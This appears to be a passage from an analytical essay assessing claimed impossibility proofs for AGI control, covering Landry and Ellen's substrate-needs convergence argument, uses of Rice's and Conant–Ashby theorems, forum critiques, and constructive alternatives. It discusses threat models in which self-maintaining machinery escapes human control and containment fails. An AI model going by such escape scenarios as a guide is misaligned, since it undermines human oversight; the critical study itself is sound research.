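Remmelt Ellen, the summary's co-author, has also spent years explaining the work of Forrest Landry, a philosopher who argues that no AGI can stay safe in the long term. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes a research programme in which researchers would first look for theoretical limits on controlling any AGI, then for processes that lie beyond those limits and push an AGI towards unsafe conditions, and finally for a contradiction between such a process and long-term safety.

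The definitions are unusual. "Long term" means forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. "Safety" means an AGI's operation leaves conditions on Earth within the range people need to survive. By this definition, an AGI could be safe even if it ignored everything people told it. A system that served people well for 900 years might still count as unsafe.

Undecidability is part of the definition of general AI. Under this definition, a general AI can act in several domains and modify itself, so its overall algorithm is "effectively arbitrary", and it is "inherently undecidable" whether the builders alone fully determine the system's agency and intentions.

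This resembles Rice's theorem but does not follow from it. Landry applies "arbitrary" and "undecidable" to a single system, but in the theorem both words concern all the programs a verifier must handle. Whether builders fully determine a system's intentions is also not a property of the function it computes, because two teams could produce the same program in different ways.

The programme's main argument, which Ellen calls substrate-needs convergence, does not need Rice's theorem. It runs roughly as follows:

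1. An AGI consists of many connected parts, and it can maintain itself without people.
2. Parts wear out, so the machinery has to make replacements, and the parts change over time.
3. Parts whose effects on their surroundings help to keep them in existence, or to produce more of them, become more common.
4. Machines need different conditions from people. People need surroundings at around room temperature, for example, while making hardware can involve extreme heat and pressure.
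5. No control system inside the machinery can detect and correct all the effects of its parts, so it cannot stop the environment from changing to suit the machines.
6. Conditions eventually leave the range in which people can survive.

Landry has estimated that this would take less than 500 years. The argument is about evolution and engineering, and much of it depends on step 5. A control system cannot track every effect but may not need to. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without tracking each air molecule. Ellen accepts that machines can measure and regulate temperature and pressure, but replies that the machinery would also need countless other conditions, and that its built-in correction methods could not stop its parts from bringing those conditions about. He adds that small effects can grow into large ones.

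He states the underlying question well when he asks whether the control that is possible is greater than the control that is necessary. We can't determine either amount from Rice's theorem or the Conant–Ashby theorem.

In one discussion, a critic argued that an aligned AI would notice and prevent the drift, and could build successors with enough error correction to stay unchanged almost indefinitely. Error-correcting codes add extra data to a file so that a computer can detect and repair damage. Ellen answered that this assumes the control he believes to be impossible. He also said that correcting errors at one level of a system does little to correct them at a higher level, where errors are harder to define.

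He is right that a perfect copy of a harmful program is still harmful. But accurate copying also weakens his own argument, because selection needs variation. If machines could preserve their designs closely enough and check any change before adopting it, step 3 would have much less effect. Ellen expects learning, wear and contact with the outside world to keep producing variation faster than any system could check it. Researchers could try to model or measure the rates of variation and checking.

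Another critic pointed out that failures in semiconductor factories do not build up until everybody inside is dead, because people and automated systems notice errors and correct them. Ellen replied that these factories depend on a large human economy for materials, energy and labour, so they would stop running if they became too dangerous to people. Fully self-sufficient machinery would not have this constraint. A factory's safety record is therefore weak evidence about such machinery, but this does not show that the remaining controls would fail.

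### Headlines, forum replies and claims of proof

Popular accounts could easily present the containment paper by Alfonseca and colleagues as a refutation of safe AI, because its title leaves out the word "total" and the small error rate that the revised paper allows.

Melo and colleagues' paper received similar treatment. *The Impossible Guarantee*, a blog post by thesythesis.ai, claims that a "Nature paper" has proved it mathematically impossible to verify AI alignment. The paper appeared in *Scientific Reports*, a different journal from the same publisher. The post's opening claim also omits the essential word "arbitrary", which the post adds soon afterwards. It then concludes that controlling what an AI system is authorised to do is a better product strategy than aligning it. That may be good advice, but a theorem about verifiers cannot show which product strategy is better.

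On LessWrong, one reader of von Wendt and Ellen's summary agreed that controlling a superintelligence would be a severe problem but denied that the summary proved anything impossible. The reader complained that it discussed two extreme forms of control and dismissed everything between them for not guaranteeing both safety and control, without showing that nothing in between could work. This is a fair description of the summary, which says that no safe design for superintelligence exists and, a little later, that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts.

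Linda Linsefors, whose feedback Ellen shared, thought the summary emphasised some of the weakest parts of Yampolskiy's paper. She considered the paper's survey of impossibility arguments from other fields more important. For most of these arguments, the summary names only the discipline, so readers can't check the hypotheses of the individual results.

In a discussion of the campaign group Stop AI and the claim that AGI is more than 99% likely to cause human extinction, a harsher critic said that the core arguments Ellen endorsed had the usual marks of crankery. The critic cited invented scientific language and a claimed proof that safe AI is impossible, which had no formal mathematical reasoning to support it. The critic had looked through parts of Landry's long book on metaphysics and found that it used words such as "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in nonstandard senses.

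Ellen answered that he had never claimed a mathematical proof. He said that Landry's reasoning used its own formal notation, and that he and his colleagues had stopped calling it a "proof" because readers took that to mean a mathematical one. He described the comparisons with Gödel's theorems and Galois theory, a branch of algebra, as a teaching device for readers who already knew those subjects. He asked critics to find a false premise or an invalid step instead of judging the argument by its style or its author's reputation.

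Ellen is right that an unfamiliar style does not make an argument wrong. But, as the critic said, whoever claims to have derived the conclusion is responsible for making the steps checkable, and a notation that few people can read does not do that. Ellen herself describes the comparisons with Gödel and Galois as analogies, so they give the argument no mathematical support.

In the same exchange, Ellen said the Conant–Ashby theorem shows a limit on a system's ability to model a more complex system that contains it. The theorem shows no such limit, since it allows a regulator to merge any number of states.

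Ellen also reported that Landry was working with the researcher Anders Sandberg on a mathematical model of whether people could contain an AGI. The critic predicted a result similar to Rice's theorem or the Conant–Ashby theorem, which would not be crankery but would rest on premises too strong for it to be very relevant to AI. Anyone can test that prediction by checking the premises once the result is public.

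### The main uses compared

Most of the formal papers derive corollaries, while the forum posts more often cite a theorem without deriving anything from it. The last column gives the premise each use needs, stated or not.

| Use | Kind | Bridging premise |
|---|---|---|
| Rice: no algorithm decides a non-trivial semantic property for all programs | Theorem | None |
| Jilk: no algorithm can check every agent against a given rule | Corollary | An agent is a program, and the rule depends only on its actions and observations |
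| Alfonseca and colleagues: no algorithm identifies every harmful program | Corollary | A program can call a routine that harms people |
| Alfonseca and colleagues: nobody can contain a superintelligence | Corollary with a premise left unstated | Containment needs a correct verdict on every program and input |
| Melo and colleagues: no verifier can judge the alignment of every AI model | Corollary | AI models are programs with unlimited memory, and a computable judge defines alignment |
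| Gumbau Mezquita: no algorithm certifies AGI infallibly and completely | Corollary | AGI can express any computable function, and the verifier must handle all such systems or all finite hardware |
| *The Two Boundaries*: no algorithm can enforce behavioural rules perfectly | Corollary | Supervisors must judge any program in a general-purpose language |
| Yampolskiy: people cannot control what they cannot model | Analogy | Control requires detailed understanding |
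| Ellen and Landry: comparisons with Gödel's theorems | Analogy | Control of an AGI's effects has limits like those of formal proof |
| von Wendt and Ellen: people cannot test AGI for safety | Bare citation | Testing a candidate system is as hard as testing arbitrary programs |
| *Why humans won’t control superhuman AIs*: nobody can certify an AI system as safe | Bare citation | What no algorithm can do for every program, nobody can do for one |
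| Effective Altruism Forum post: absolute control is impossible | Bare citation | A safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees |

### From an analogy to a proof

An analogy can still suggest a design or a theorem. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) calls computability theory "a useful design analogy" for predicting a quantum system when the prediction can affect how the system is controlled. It points out that the limits Turing and Rice found encouraged language designers to use type systems, which trade some freedom for reliability.

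Suppose a device predicts whether a lamp will be on in a minute, and the lamp's controller reads the prediction and does the opposite. The device will always be wrong, but it can be right if the controller has no access to the prediction until the minute is over. Similarly, during a run, the paper's "Gödel-safe" architectures block the causal path that creates the obstruction. The analogy with the halting problem suggests where to look for the limit and the remedy, but the paper has to establish both for its own setting.

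Other researchers look for results with assumptions closer to real systems. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports a proof, from work still in progress, that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own semantic properties are NP-complete. This result would apply to finite problems, which Rice's theorem does not cover, but it would still concern the worst case. Young also argues that any specification of an ambiguous idea such as "harm" must be incomplete, and therefore proposes safety limits that physical devices enforce whatever the software does. A fuse, for example, cuts the current at a fixed level without any definition of harm.

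*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) offers a setting in which regulation and computability meet. It treats the world and its regulator as two Turing machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, and proves probabilistic theorems about them. In a setting of this type, one can derive an undecidability result about regulation directly:

1. Take any program p and any input x.
2. Let the regulator run p on x and send the world a signal if p halts.
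3. Let the world output "ok" at every step until it receives the signal, and then output X.
4. The world outputs X exactly when p halts on x. No algorithm can therefore determine, for every world and regulator, whether the regulator keeps the world from outputting X.

This result is a corollary that relies on the modelling assumption of unlimited memory. Unlike the argument that people cannot control what they cannot model, it does not depend on what "model" means. It also does not prevent engineers from proving that a particular regulator works in a particular world.

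Ellen cites the CAP theorem as an example of an impossibility that engineers came to accept. They wanted databases spread over many computers to return the latest data, to answer every request, and to keep working when connections failed. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that no system could do all three, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version in 2002 after defining each requirement exactly. The core of the proof is that if the connection between two computers fails and one of them then receives new data, the other must either return old data or fail to answer when a user asks for it. Designers now choose which requirement to relax when a connection fails. A comparable theorem about AGI would need equally exact definitions of control and safety, and a proof that no system can satisfy both.
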